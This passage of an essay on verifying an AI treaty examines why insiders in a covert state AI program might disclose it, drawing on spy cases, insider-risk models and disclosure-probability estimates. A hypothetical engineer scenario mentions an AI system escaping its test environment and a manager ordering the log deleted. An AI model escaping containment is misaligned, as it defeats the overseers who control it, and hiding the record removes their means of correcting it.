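For many insiders, the safest choice would be to report anonymously and stay at work rather than seek asylum. This protects the whole family as long as nobody suspects the source. The verifier could use the tip to choose where to look, then act publicly only on what its own satellite pictures or customs records showed. The forbidden work would continue while the verifier gathered this evidence. Protecting the source this way would be hardest in a small research project, where any accurate report would point to a handful of people. The verifier would still need an escape plan for each source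 in case he came under suspicion.

### Why a verifier should not use blackmail

A verifier could in theory blackmail a program's staff into talking. Apart from the ethical problems, this would probably fail because the accused state would say that its engineer had lied under duress, and neutral governments would have good reason to believe it. Unlike an intelligence service, which often needs only to convince itself, a verifier needs evidence that persuades others.

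Blackmail would also make scientists avoid the inspectors, even scientists who might otherwise have come forward freely. A state that suspected inspectors of collecting information about its scientists' affairs and debts would have a respectable excuse for refusing interviews.

Some tools that Scher lists come close to this line. One is the sting operation, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project and catch researchers who are willing to join. It could deter people from joining a real one, but it would also teach researchers to distrust strangers who raise the subject, and an insider who wants to report a program has to trust a stranger. Scher also mentions polygraphs, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening staff.

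Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews with her to guard against misconduct. This would prevent an inspector from threatening her, but it would also put her government in the room, and she may fear it much more than the inspector. An observer from a neutral state could protect her from the inspector without exposing her to the people she might accuse.

Leniency is a more defensible way to use an insider's fear. Under the treaty that Scher has in mind, taking part in forbidden research could lead to prison, so anyone who had worked on a covert program would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Competition authorities face a similar problem with price-fixing cartels, and many of them spare the first company that confesses. Member states could promise not to punish insiders for working on a program if they reported it. The insider's fear would still come from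 the violation, and the verifier would be offering a way out instead of adding a threat.

### Friends, relatives and handlers

People who spy to ingratiate themselves usually think of it as helping. Herbig gives the example of Nathaniel Nicholson, who helped his father, a former CIA officer already in prison for spying, deal with the Russians. Rosario Ames helped her husband Aldrich. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, helped journalists as an expert source, and Herbig thinks he got carried away with the role when he disclosed the names of CIA officers.

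Herbig draws on research about fraud to explain why it is so easy to spy for a friend. People like to help those they identify with, and they don't think of it as unethical while they are doing it. A spy knows that punishment could be severe, but it is distant and uncertain, while his friend's gratitude is immediate.

In a covert AI program this tendency would mostly protect the secret. Disclosure would give strangers a smaller chance of some future disaster, while the insider's colleagues might lose their work or go to prison within weeks. A researcher who has spent three years on a closed site with the same 20 people may be unable to expose them, even if convinced that the project is dangerous.

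Attachments outside the program could instead encourage an insider to reveal it. An AI researcher may have a former supervisor or a close friend in another country. In the American data, friends and relatives recruited several of the recent spies. A verifier could make sure that AI researchers everywhere know how to pass on a message, so that an insider's friend would know whom to contact. The friend would have to be careful, because the insider's security service could be reading the messages between them.

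Another attachment forms between the spy and the handler after spying begins. The handler calms the spy, deals with emergencies and is often the only person the spy can talk to about what he is doing. A CIA study of the psychology of espionage, which Herbig quotes, calls the relationship highly personal, intense and emotional, at least for the spy.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years. He was obsessively careful, and he became upset when a signal went unanswered. In March 2000, less than a year before his arrest, he left his handlers a letter saying that he had come close to sacrificing himself for them and had received silence in return. "I hate silence," he wrote, and asked them at least to say goodbye after "a long and lonely time". In November he wrote again, reminding them that he now risked the death penalty and warning that "giving up on me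 would be a mistake". Herbig compares the tone to that of a lover who fears rejection.

Hanssen was writing to people who had paid him well, and he wanted more money from them, so some of this may be salesmanship. He also enjoyed beating the system. But his loneliness is believable, because he could tell nobody at work what he was doing. The letters suggest that the bond helped keep him spying, but not that it made him start, since he offered himself to the KGB before he had a handler there.

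Hanssen hid his name from the Russians and dealt with them mainly through letters and packages, and his handlers changed over the years. Tolkachev accepted a new handler without hesitation. Both men seem to have needed a particular friend less than an assurance that somebody capable was paying attention. A treaty office could give that assurance without meeting the insider, but it would have to answer quickly, follow the procedures it had promised, and have someone on duty who knew the case. Hanssen hated silence from the Russians, and an ordinary tip line that sends only an automatic reply would leave an insider with the same silence.

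An office could not easily do everything a good handler does. Some of a handler's warmth is manipulation, and an organization that answers to all its member states could hardly train its staff to feign friendship with their citizens. It would also have reason to avoid too close a bond, because a lonely informant who wants to please may exaggerate or guess when he doesn't know the answer. An intelligence service can allow for this in private, but a verifier may have to base an accusation against a government on what the informant says.

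### Grievance as a second motive

Resentment is common among spies, but it is often not their main reason. The coders found disgruntlement in 59 people across Herbig's three groups. It was the only motive for 11 of them and the only or main motive for 27, or 46 percent. Money was the only or main motive for 75 percent of the people it motivated.

This is probably because a grievance gives a person a reason to hurt an employer but not a reason to choose any particular way of doing it, and selling secrets is a dangerous way. Resentment is good at weakening a person's objections to something he already had a reason to do. Most people feel they owe their employer loyalty partly in return for fair treatment. If they think they have been cheated, taking money for a document may seem more like collecting what they are owed. Someone who has lost hope of promotion also has less to lose.

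Edward Lee Howard, one of the former CIA officers who betrayed Tolkachev, is an example. The CIA had trained him for Moscow and told him about its operations there. In 1983, shortly before he was due to leave, it dismissed him after polygraph tests suggested that he had lied about drug use and petty theft. Howard was furious and short of money. He began dealing with the KGB the following year and escaped to the Soviet Union in 1985. Many officers lose their jobs without betraying secrets, but the dismissal gave Howard more reason to betray the CIA and left him with less to lose.

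Researchers at AI laboratories have plenty to resent, because they compete for credit and for time on scarce chips, and chip time determines whose ideas get a proper test. Quarrels might be worse in a covert program than in an open one, because the program would have only the chips it had managed to hide, and a researcher who lost an argument could not take the idea elsewhere.

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a graduate-student intern of deliberately interfering with a team's training runs. Chinese media reported that he was angry about how the team divided its computing resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and sued him in November for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company also said that online claims of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

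If ByteDance's account is right, his resentment led to sabotage, and there is no sign that he gave anything to a rival, a journalist or a government. Sabotage makes sense as revenge because it hurts the people who caused the grievance, and the saboteur can hope they will mistake it for a technical fault. Telling outsiders about the project would not have hurt the colleagues who got the chips. In a covert program, sabotage might delay the work for a while but would give the verifier no information.

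The affair became public in October, when messages about it spread through Chinese chat groups, apparently from people who knew the team. ByteDance confirmed only then that it had dismissed him. People who might never have reported their employer were willing to gossip about a colleague. The staff of a secret program would have stronger reasons to be discreet, but word of a quarrel among them could still get out this way.

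Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in the same year, and tied it to his belief about the dangers of AI. He had led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. When he left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He did not reveal technical secrets, and went to work for Anthropic.

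Leike could take his complaint to the public and find another job in the same field. Someone in a covert program could do neither, so a similar complaint might be more likely to lead to a secret report. The program's managers would know this and have a strong reason to keep an unhappy researcher comfortable and under watch instead of dismissing her. This would reduce the chance of another Howard, but she would keep learning about the program.

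A grievance can damage a witness's credibility even when the testimony is true. Mirzayanov had a dispute with his managers and Hussein Kamel was fleeing a family feud, but both men told the truth about important things. The accused government is still likely to describe such a witness as a bitter former employee. It helps a verifier to ask about quarrels early, before the accused state announces them.

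### Recognition and the cost of secrecy

Recognition has grown faster than any other motive among American spies, and Herbig interprets this mainly as ambition for a better career or more influence.

The fuller record of recent cases can't explain all of the growth in recognition as a motive. Between the earliest and latest groups, the share of people with that motive rose about ninefold, while the number of motives per person rose by only about a third. Some of the growth is therefore probably real, unless coders have become more likely to notice ambition in particular.

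Ambition usually keeps people inside an organization that can promote them, but it could turn researchers against a covert AI program because secrecy takes away much of what they work for. Researchers build careers on papers, citations and conference talks, and one who joined a secret project at 28 might have none to list from it at 35. ByteDance's intern had a public reputation to fall back on. Within weeks of the lawsuit, a paper with him as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. If he had done the same work in a covert program, his managers could have erased it.

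Outsiders may notice when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery of his. He found no responses and almost nothing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A verifier could similarly watch for good AI researchers who stop publishing. But many of them already work for companies that publish little, and a treaty that banned the research would also stop honest researchers from publishing it.

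For the same reason, the loss may hurt less than it seems. People who have worked at a secretive company have already traded publication for pay, and a state can offer other forms of recognition. The Soviet government gave prizes for secret weapons work, including the prize that angered Mirzayanov. China kept the name of Yu Min, a leading designer of its hydrogen bomb, secret until the late 1980s, then gave him and 22 other weapons and space scientists a medal in 1999. A researcher could accept years of obscurity for the promise of becoming a national hero, particularly if she expected her project to succeed.

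An insider who reports confidentially gets no public recognition, but the verifier could recognize her privately. It could let her talk to scientists who understand the work and can tell her that her information matters. This might mean a good deal to her after years in which only her managers could judge her. It would mean more if she could learn what her report had led to, but a verifier that told her about a coming inspection would risk alerting the program.

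The verifier could also promise the insider public credit later, if she wanted it and her family was safe. That would suit a patient person. Someone who badly wants recognition may prefer to go to a newspaper, or may be unable to resist hinting to a friend about what she did, and the security service could hear of it before the verifier had acted.

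## From motive to disclosure

A motive alone rarely leads anyone to give a secret away. According to Herbig, a person usually also needs an opportunity, the means, weak restraints from conscience or other people, and often a trigger, an event that pushes them to act on an intention they already had. Researchers who want to stop insiders have modeled how these factors combine. A verifier can use the same models to work out where a member of a covert AI program who is willing to disclose it would probably give up.

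### The critical path

The best-known model is the critical path, which the psychologist Eric Shaw has developed with colleagues over about 20 years. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes four steps that lead to a "hostile act", which covers spying, leaks, sabotage and workplace shootings.

The path begins with predispositions, the things a person brings to the job. They include illnesses that affect judgment, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, and contact with criminals or rivals. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. John Walker burgled a gas station and enlisted after a judge offered him a choice between the military and jail.

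Stressors come next, and they may be personal, professional or financial. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian who passed secrets to South Africa, did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. Shaw and Sellers also cite a 2010 analysis in which 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before contacting a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before handing anything over. The second figure had to be at least as high as the first because it covers a longer period. Most employees who stay in a job for several years probably get a poor review or have a quarrel too.

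The person then starts to behave in ways that worry others, such as missing work, arguing or breaking security rules. Chelsea Manning, for example, posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility. In one study of insiders who attacked computer systems, 80 percent had come to their employer's attention before the attack.

The last step before the act is a bad response by the organization, either too weak or too harsh. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning. After a violent episode, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to classified files. In another case, a company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because its security staff had treated him rudely and angrily.

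Shaw and Sellers stress that the order is approximate, that risk grows as these factors accumulate, and that a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act. Good management or other support can take someone off the path at any step. Their evidence for the order is an unpublished manuscript, and they list the sequence among the hypotheses still to test.

The critical path model treats behavior that a verifier hopes for as a danger. If an engineer objected to a secret treaty violation, a security officer using the model would record her objection as concerning behavior and her friends abroad as a risk. By the model's standard, a kind manager who persuaded her to stay quiet would have succeeded. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a 2024 update, Shaw adds a stressor that fits her even better, a conflict between an employee's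 norms and the employer's. His example is resentment of workplace health rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. He wants managers to understand such conflicts and discuss them with staff, and the managers of a covert program could follow the same advice.

Shaw and Sellers also write that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile acts against their organizations. This may hold for sabotage and shootings, but it seems to describe Pasechnik and Chang poorly, since both held senior posts for years before they objected to the work. Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could score a potential agent on the same factors to judge whether he is open to recruitment or too great a risk. A verifier that looked for informants this way would find many heavy drinkers and rule-breakers, whose testimony the accused state could easily attack.

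### Comparing insiders with people who did no harm

Like the lists of motives, the critical path needs testing against people who had the same troubles and harmed nobody. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC study, found few studies with psychological data on insiders, and many of those relied on individual cases or assessments made after the fact. Baweja and colleagues considered it too early to screen every defense applicant for predispositions. The center's director calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive model.

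The American research organization MITRE goes further in *Our Approach* and rules out using the path to make predictions, detect malicious insiders or generate risk scores. Shaw and his colleagues do generate risk scores with it, using one tool that takes about two hours per case and a shorter one that takes 20 minutes. Shaw replies that the path was never meant to be definitive and that analysts find it useful for organizing what they know.

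In a pilot comparison by the model's developers, employees with a clean record scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27.0, and past offenders scored 51.7. The scores rise as the developers expected, but this is weak evidence that the model can predict who will offend. Investigators gather far more information about an offender than about an employee nobody suspects, so they have more chances to find a drinking problem or a bad divorce. People also get referred for investigation because of the kind of behavior the score counts.

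MITRE (2024) used a design with a proper comparison group. In two experiments, each with 150 employees, participants searched for and collected sensitive information on a real corporate network but did not remove it. Those in the malicious role searched differently from the others. These differences could help a security team recognize a search for secrets already under way, but the team can't use them to predict who would decide to start one, because the researchers assigned the participants their task.

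Most people who show even a good warning sign would be loyal, because spies are so rare. Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of loyal staff, and that one person in 100,000 is a spy. In a workforce of 100,000, a security office that investigated everyone with the sign would investigate about 5,000 innocent people and would still miss the spy one time in five. A verifier searching for potential informants would have the same problem, which is another reason for it to be easy for informants to reach.

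### A private sense of failure

The critical path mainly describes events that other people could notice. The psychiatrist David Charney thinks the decision to spy depends on something they may not see, the "intolerable sense of personal failure" that he found behind the wish for money. He thinks spies driven by ideology or revenge are also trying to repair their self-esteem, and that each spy defines failure privately. Irvin, his co-author, compares a stated motive to a car. The car lets its owner speed, but he speeds because he wants to. Irvin makes an exception for coercion, since a blackmailed person gains no self-respect by spying.

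Charney divides the life of a spy into ten stages:

1. Early experiences make him sensitive to failure.
2. Stresses pile up and he spirals downward.
3. He reaches a crisis, which he resolves by deciding to spy.
4. After recruitment he feels better about himself.
5. Remorse sets in, as on a morning after.
6. He settles into an active career as a spy.
7. He goes through one or more dormant periods.
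8. He senses that arrest may be near.
9. The authorities arrest him.
10. He broods in jail.

The theory would explain why a debt that one person shrugs off drives another to approach a foreign embassy. But the theory is almost impossible to test, because the failure is privately defined. A psychiatrist can conclude that even a spy with a successful career felt like a failure, and most people have had some setback that would qualify. Irvin acknowledges that very many people with security clearances suffer disappointments, and he leaves open why only a few respond by spying.

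Charney based his theory on interviews with three convicted spies: Robert Hanssen, Brian Regan and Earl Pitts, an FBI agent. He met them as a member of their defense teams. Charney and Irvin think this made the men less guarded, which is plausible, but a man seeking a lighter sentence may also prefer to seem wounded rather than greedy. Because all three were in custody, Charney's sequence was almost certain to end in jail. He did not meet anyone who had spied for a year and then stopped unnoticed, or who had reached the crisis and turned back.

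A larger set of interviews supports part of the theory. For Project Slammer, American intelligence researchers interviewed 30 imprisoned spies and people who had known them. Their 1990 interim report found that the spies thought of themselves as special, felt dissatisfied, and had come to see spying as their only or easiest way out. The initial excitement faded and the stress grew, but fear of punishment kept them from trying to stop. The two accounts differ on remorse, because the Slammer spies showed none until they were caught. They may have felt it earlier and hidden it, as Charney's fifth stage would imply.

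Charney believes that at certain stages a spy would confess if offered the right incentive. He and Irvin want the United States to create a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, separate from the existing agencies, to encourage such confessions. A treaty's whistleblower program follows similar logic, since people who feel trapped may come forward if offered a safe way to do so.

### Crises and triggers

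In a 2017 study, Herbig counted what was happening in spies' lives just before they began spying. She follows the CIA psychologist Terry Thompson, who describes two stages. First, a problem builds for months while the person thinks about spying and resists. Then a smaller event, such as one more lawyer's bill in the middle of a divorce, leads the person to start.

| What happened | Number of the 209 Americans |
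|---|---|
| **Triggers** | |
| Immediate financial crisis | 16 (8%) |
| Conflict at work or with another person | 16 (8%) |
| Separation or divorce | 5 (2%) |
| Threat to self or family | 2 (1%) |
| **Problems and changes in the six months before** | |
| Trouble with debt | 68 (33%) |
| Marital problems | 20 (10%) |
| Start of an affair | 20 (10%) |
| Separation or divorce | 19 (9%) |
| Move to a new home or place | 13 (6%) |
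| New engagement or marriage | 11 (5%) |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 (3%) |

The coders identified a trigger for 39 people at most, fewer than one in five. The others may have had one too, since Herbig warns that much of the information is missing. A newspaper report of a trial is more likely to mention a bankruptcy than an insult from a colleague. Herbig also has no comparison figures for people who kept their secrets, and a third of all cleared staff may well have trouble with debt at some point.

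Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, studied a narrower group of 83 people who had removed material from the US Defense Department without permission, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, and a third settled disagreements. In 20 cases (24 percent), an event at work, such as a demotion, a refused request for leave or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision to take material. Relationship troubles contributed in eight cases and a personal loss in four. Only nine people had sought a particular job in order to take material. The rest seem to have changed after they were hired, as Project Slammer also found.

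Before their arrest, 21 of the 83 told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing. Ten told friends and nine told colleagues. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behavior, and in 23 of those someone reported it. These shares are probably higher than among insiders in general, because people who told nobody and behaved normally were less likely to be reported, arrested, and included in the study.

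Estimates of how many insiders give visible warning differ widely, and they are lower when researchers look for more dramatic behavior. Shaw and Sellers cite 80 percent, a figure that includes lateness and arguments. Jaros and colleagues found visible warning in 32 cases, or 39 percent of their group. In Herbig's data, 16 people, or 8 percent, behaved radically differently before they began spying.

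Colleagues are often reluctant to report one another. In a 1994 American poll, respondents were evenly split between reporting a security violation at once and first trying to persuade the person to stop. People in later focus groups said they would report a colleague if the threat was serious and clearly about security. Staff of a covert program who believed that a rival state was cheating would probably see a colleague's doubts as such a threat, so an insider who confided in the wrong person could be reported and stopped before disclosing anything.

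### Someone to tell

A person who has decided to disclose still needs a recipient. Volunteers among recent American spies most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, which is easy to find and certain to belong to the government it represents. Even so, 28 of the 83 people in Jaros and colleagues' study dealt at some point with an undercover agent or informant. Recipients can also doubt volunteers. Tolkachev was a real one, but the CIA suspected for over a year that he was a KGB trap. An insider and a verifier each need a reason to believe the other is genuine.

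Baker and colleagues propose to solve this by bringing the staff to the verifier. The state would regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has physically secured, so nobody would have to explain the trip. Ordinary tools for private communication, such as the anonymity network Tor, protect a message while it travels, but they can't help someone who types it in front of a camera or on a computer that the state has already compromised.

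Inside the room, an employee could check what the state has declared about her own work. The state would load its declarations onto a personal computer. A representative of each side would supervise the room, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The verifier would therefore learn only her answer, and her employer could not see how she reacted to a false statement. The verifier would also take a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, to confirm that she had read the same declarations the state made elsewhere.

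| Measure | What it protects against | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regular visits to a secured building | Hacked devices, cameras, a suspicious journey | The state leaves the hidden team off the list |
| Visits of equal length for everyone | Managers noticing who stayed to talk | Only a few people could have known what the verifier later acts on |
| Staff check declarations about their own work | The need to steal documents or to know about the whole project | Each person's fragment looks true, or everyone has agreed to lie |
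| The verifier checks who the visitors are | Impostors and incomplete groups | Key staff have no public record |
| Both sides agree on permitted questions | Theft of legitimate secrets, pressure on staff | The state uses the questions to coach its staff |

The verifier could check identities by comparing visitors with their publications and social media, testing whether they know what someone in their job should know, and seeing whether the team is a normal size. Any impostor the state sent could reveal the deception, but the state would choose impostors for loyalty. A coached engineer who really works on the declared project would pass every test.

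The agreement on questions also has a drawback. Baker and colleagues want the state to be able to learn from its employees whether the verifier has pressed them for technical secrets. A security officer could use the same conversation to find out what each employee said. Keeping visits equal in length does not protect employees from being interrogated afterward, although someone who had only clicked "false" beside one declaration would have little else to hide.

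The number of visits seems manageable for AI developers. Baker and colleagues count 529 listed contributors to Meta's Llama 3 model, and one interviewer could see them all in about seven weeks at half an hour each. Sending everyone from a supplier such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, would be impractical. The verifier would have to select the most relevant staff or rely on anonymous online reports from those the state does not watch closely.

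### One engineer on the path

Suppose a government moves an engineer and 40 colleagues from a declared AI laboratory to a secret project in a converted warehouse. She studied abroad, still writes to her former supervisor there, and once broke a company rule to finish a test on time. On the critical path, the friendship and the broken rule are both predispositions. A strict security office would exclude her before she learned any secrets, but this one needs her skills and lets her in. According to Shaw and Sellers, most people with such a record would never act against their employer.

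Eight months later the system she is training escapes its test environment. Her team leader tells her to delete the log and carry on. In the same month her father falls ill, and the office refuses her leave. She may recover with the help of a spouse or a friend, as many people would. Charney would ask whether she feels that she has failed, even if she blames the team leader. His theory gives reason to expect a disclosure if she thinks she has become the kind of researcher she used to despise, but not if she is angry and still thinks well of herself. An observer could not tell how she sees herself.

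An engineer with doubts about the program starts asking in meetings whether the treaty allows the work, and opens files outside her own task. If a colleague reports her, the program can cut off her access, which may stop her before she discloses anything. The critical-path model works best on people who show their distress, as she does. Ana Montes, who hid her spying for more than 16 years, showed much less. An engineer who kept her doubts to herself would be harder for the program to stop and more useful to the verifier.

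How her managers respond matters most if they already know she is unhappy. They could apologize, let her visit her father and put her in charge of testing the system's safeguards. She might then decide that she can do more good inside, and the violation would continue. If they humiliate her and remove her from the project, she has a stronger reason to disclose but can offer only what she remembers. That could still be enough, because a verifier mainly needs to know where the warehouse is. Ten people in Jaros and colleagues' study memorized information instead of carrying it out. If the managers do nothing, she stays angry and keeps her access, as Manning did.

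Then her government publicly announces that it has no undeclared projects, and she decides to disclose. If the state has kept her on the list of declared staff to hide her transfer, it must send her to the verifier's building or explain her absence. She can go there with her old colleagues, read that she works on a permitted AI model, and tell the verifier that she doesn't. If the state has taken her off the list, she must find a foreign official by herself, perhaps without a passport or a private telephone. None of the models quantifies this step, but most people who had come this far would probably stop here.

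If she does report, Charney's stages suggest that her relief will give way to second thoughts, loneliness and dependence on whoever received her information. She might want to take back what she said. Her own security service could exploit this by promising forgiveness to anyone who confesses to contact with the verifier, much as Charney and Irvin's proposed office would for spies. The verifier should therefore use the first conversation to get facts it can check without her, such as the warehouse's address, the date the chips arrived and the name on the electricity account.

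## The odds that at least one insider discloses

Most people in that engineer's position would probably keep quiet, but the verifier needs only one of them to speak. The chance that at least one does depends on how many people know about the program, how long it runs, and how likely each is to disclose it in a given year.

Suppose N insiders work on the program for T years, and each has the same chance p of disclosing it in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that one insider stays silent for a year is 1 − p. The program has N × T person-years, so the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^(NT), and the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

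The table applies this to 1,000 insiders over three years. The last column gives the largest staff a state could employ while keeping the chance of any disclosure below 5 percent.

| Yearly chance p for each insider | At least one disclosure | At least two | Largest staff for under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | almost zero | 17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 0.04% | 1,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 4% | 170 |
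| 2.3 in 10,000 | 50% | 15% | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 17 |

These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p in a covert AI program, and the result is very sensitive to p. If a verifier assumes p is one in a thousand when the true value is one in ten thousand, it will expect at least one insider to disclose when probably none will.

### Estimates from American spy cases

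Herbig's count of 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015 averages 2.6 a year. According to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, 4,243,937 people were eligible for classified information in October 2019, and 2,949,756 of them had access to it. Dividing 2.6 by the larger number gives a p of about 0.6 in a million, and dividing it by the smaller gives about 0.9 in a million.

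The number of cleared people was an estimated 3.2 million in 1993 (*Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*) and peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 (*Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*), according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Government Accountability Office checked 305 clearance statistics for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. But even if the true number of cleared people were half the official one, p would only double.

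The number of spies is a bigger problem. Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access commit treason, based on about 30 people charged in the 1980s, when some three million Americans held clearances. That rate covers the whole decade, so it amounts to about one in a million a year. Herbig's database now has 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, which would raise the annual rate to 2.5 in a million. The Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, identified 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That is 22 times as many as Herbig counted over a period four years shorter, partly because it includes people who spied on private companies. Many of them never had a clearance, so dividing their number by the cleared population would be meaningless.

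Nobody knows how many spies escaped notice. If the authorities found only one in ten, p would be about 6 in a million, and a program of 1,000 people would still have a 98 percent chance of lasting three years without a disclosure. But Herbig counts people who were caught before they passed anything and many who had no clearance, and leaving them out would lower the estimate.

These cases may also be a poor guide to covert AI programs. Most cleared Americans handle routine secrets and have little reason to expose them, while many people in a covert AI program would know that their government was breaking a treaty. Their p could be far higher for that reason, or lower if the state watched them closely.

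### Estimates from exposed conspiracies

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p from three American scandals, each involving a secret that might trouble an insider's conscience. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Snowden exposed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The third was the FBI crime laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods, which Frederic Whitehurst, one of the laboratory's scientists, reported.

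Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated p from that. For PRISM he used 30,000 people and six years, and for Tuskegee 6,700 people and 25 years. Both gave a p of about 4 in a million. For the FBI laboratory he used 500 people and six years, which gave 2.45 in ten thousand, about 60 times higher. The FBI case has 3,000 person-years, the same as the example of 1,000 insiders over three years, so its p is close to the value that would give that example an even chance of exposure.

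Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not last. But his lowest estimate of the chance that any one insider discloses in a given year implies that a government could keep a smaller secret. By his calculation, about 2,500 people could keep one for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure.

In a *Correction* (2016), he fixed a mistake in his formula for groups whose size changes over time. The original formula allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. The mistake did not affect his estimates of p, because those assumed groups of constant size.

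*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises more serious criticisms. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so his p is probably too high. He also treated whole institutions as insiders, which makes p too low. The 30,000 insiders he counted for PRISM were the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA). If only 1,000 of them knew enough to expose the program, p would be about 1.2 in ten thousand, nearly 30 times Grimes's figure.

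Grimes's lowest figure is not the cautious minimum he presented it as, because some of Hagen's objections imply it is too high and others imply it is too low, and we can't say which matter more. Hagen also points out that the Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals throughout the study, so the study was hardly a secret in the usual sense.

### The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

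The Manhattan Project had about 130,000 workers at its peak in 1944. Historians have identified about half a dozen people on the project who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs. If the workforce averaged 100,000 over three years, the chance that a given worker became a spy was about 2 in 100,000 per year.

At least four of these spies worked at Los Alamos, where the staff grew from a few hundred to a few thousand. If the staff averaged 1,500 over two and a half years, p at the laboratory was about one in a thousand per year, or 50 times the figure for the whole project. This calculation is rough, and the laboratory is famous partly for its spies. Still, it is reasonable to expect a higher p among people who understood what they were building than among the construction workers and machine operators who made up most of the workforce.

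The project's own security records give a much higher figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* describes an official history that lists more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people. Over the same 300,000 person-years, that would be about one case a year for every 200 workers. At that rate, a program of 1,000 people would have about 15 leaks in three years, and the chance of having none would be negligible.

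But most of these cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A careless remark could help a verifier if the right person heard it, but it isn't a deliberate disclosure. The history also mentions about 100 suspected espionage cases, many times the number of known spies, yet the project's agents missed both Hall and Fuchs. The number of investigations therefore mostly reflects how hard security officers looked.

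The Soviet biological weapons program had one disclosure, Vladimir Pasechnik's, in the 15 years after the state created Biopreparat. If Biopreparat had 30,000 workers throughout, p was about 2 in a million. If only a tenth of them knew they were making weapons, p was about 2 in 100,000. Because these estimates rest on a single event, the true rate could easily be five times higher or many times lower.

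Silence in a small program is even weaker evidence that p is low. South Africa's nuclear weapons staff averaged perhaps 200 people over ten years, and none of them publicly exposed the program. If p had been as high as one in a thousand a year, the chance that nobody talked would still have been about one in seven.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly p | Chance of a disclosure, 1,000 people over three years |
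|---|---|---|
| Known American spies since 1990, among all cleared people | 0.6 in a million | 0.2% |
| Taylor and Snow, 1980s | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| Biopreparat, all staff | 2.2 in a million | 0.7% |
| Grimes, PRISM and Tuskegee | 4 in a million | 1% |
| Manhattan Project, all staff | 20 in a million | 6% |
| Grimes, FBI laboratory | 245 in a million | 52% |
| Los Alamos only | About 1,000 in a million | 95% |

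The highest estimate is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from differences in who counts as an insider. The low estimates divide by everybody who had a clearance or a job at the institution, while the two highest divide by the staff of one laboratory. A verifier that uses a high p, such as the Los Alamos rate, must therefore use a small N that includes only the people who understand the program and leaves out workers such as the site's electricians.

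### People who are not independent

The formula treats insiders as independent, but the same managers choose them all. A state that screens well lowers p for everyone at once, so adding more people helps the verifier much less than the formula implies.

Suppose nine out of ten covert programs screen their staff so well that p is one in a million, and the tenth screens badly and has a p of one in a hundred. The average p is about one in a thousand, for which the formula gives a 95 percent chance of disclosure among 1,000 people over three years. But the nine careful programs would almost certainly stay secret and only the careless one would be exposed, so the chance that a given program is exposed is about 10 percent. Uncertainty about a p that the whole staff shares always lowers the odds of disclosure below what the formula gives for the average p, so a verifier shouldn't average the estimates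 in the table and put the result into the formula.

Shared beliefs have the same effect. The official history of the Manhattan Project attributed the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. If a whole AI team believes that a rival is cheating, recruiting another 100 people who share that belief adds little risk of disclosure.

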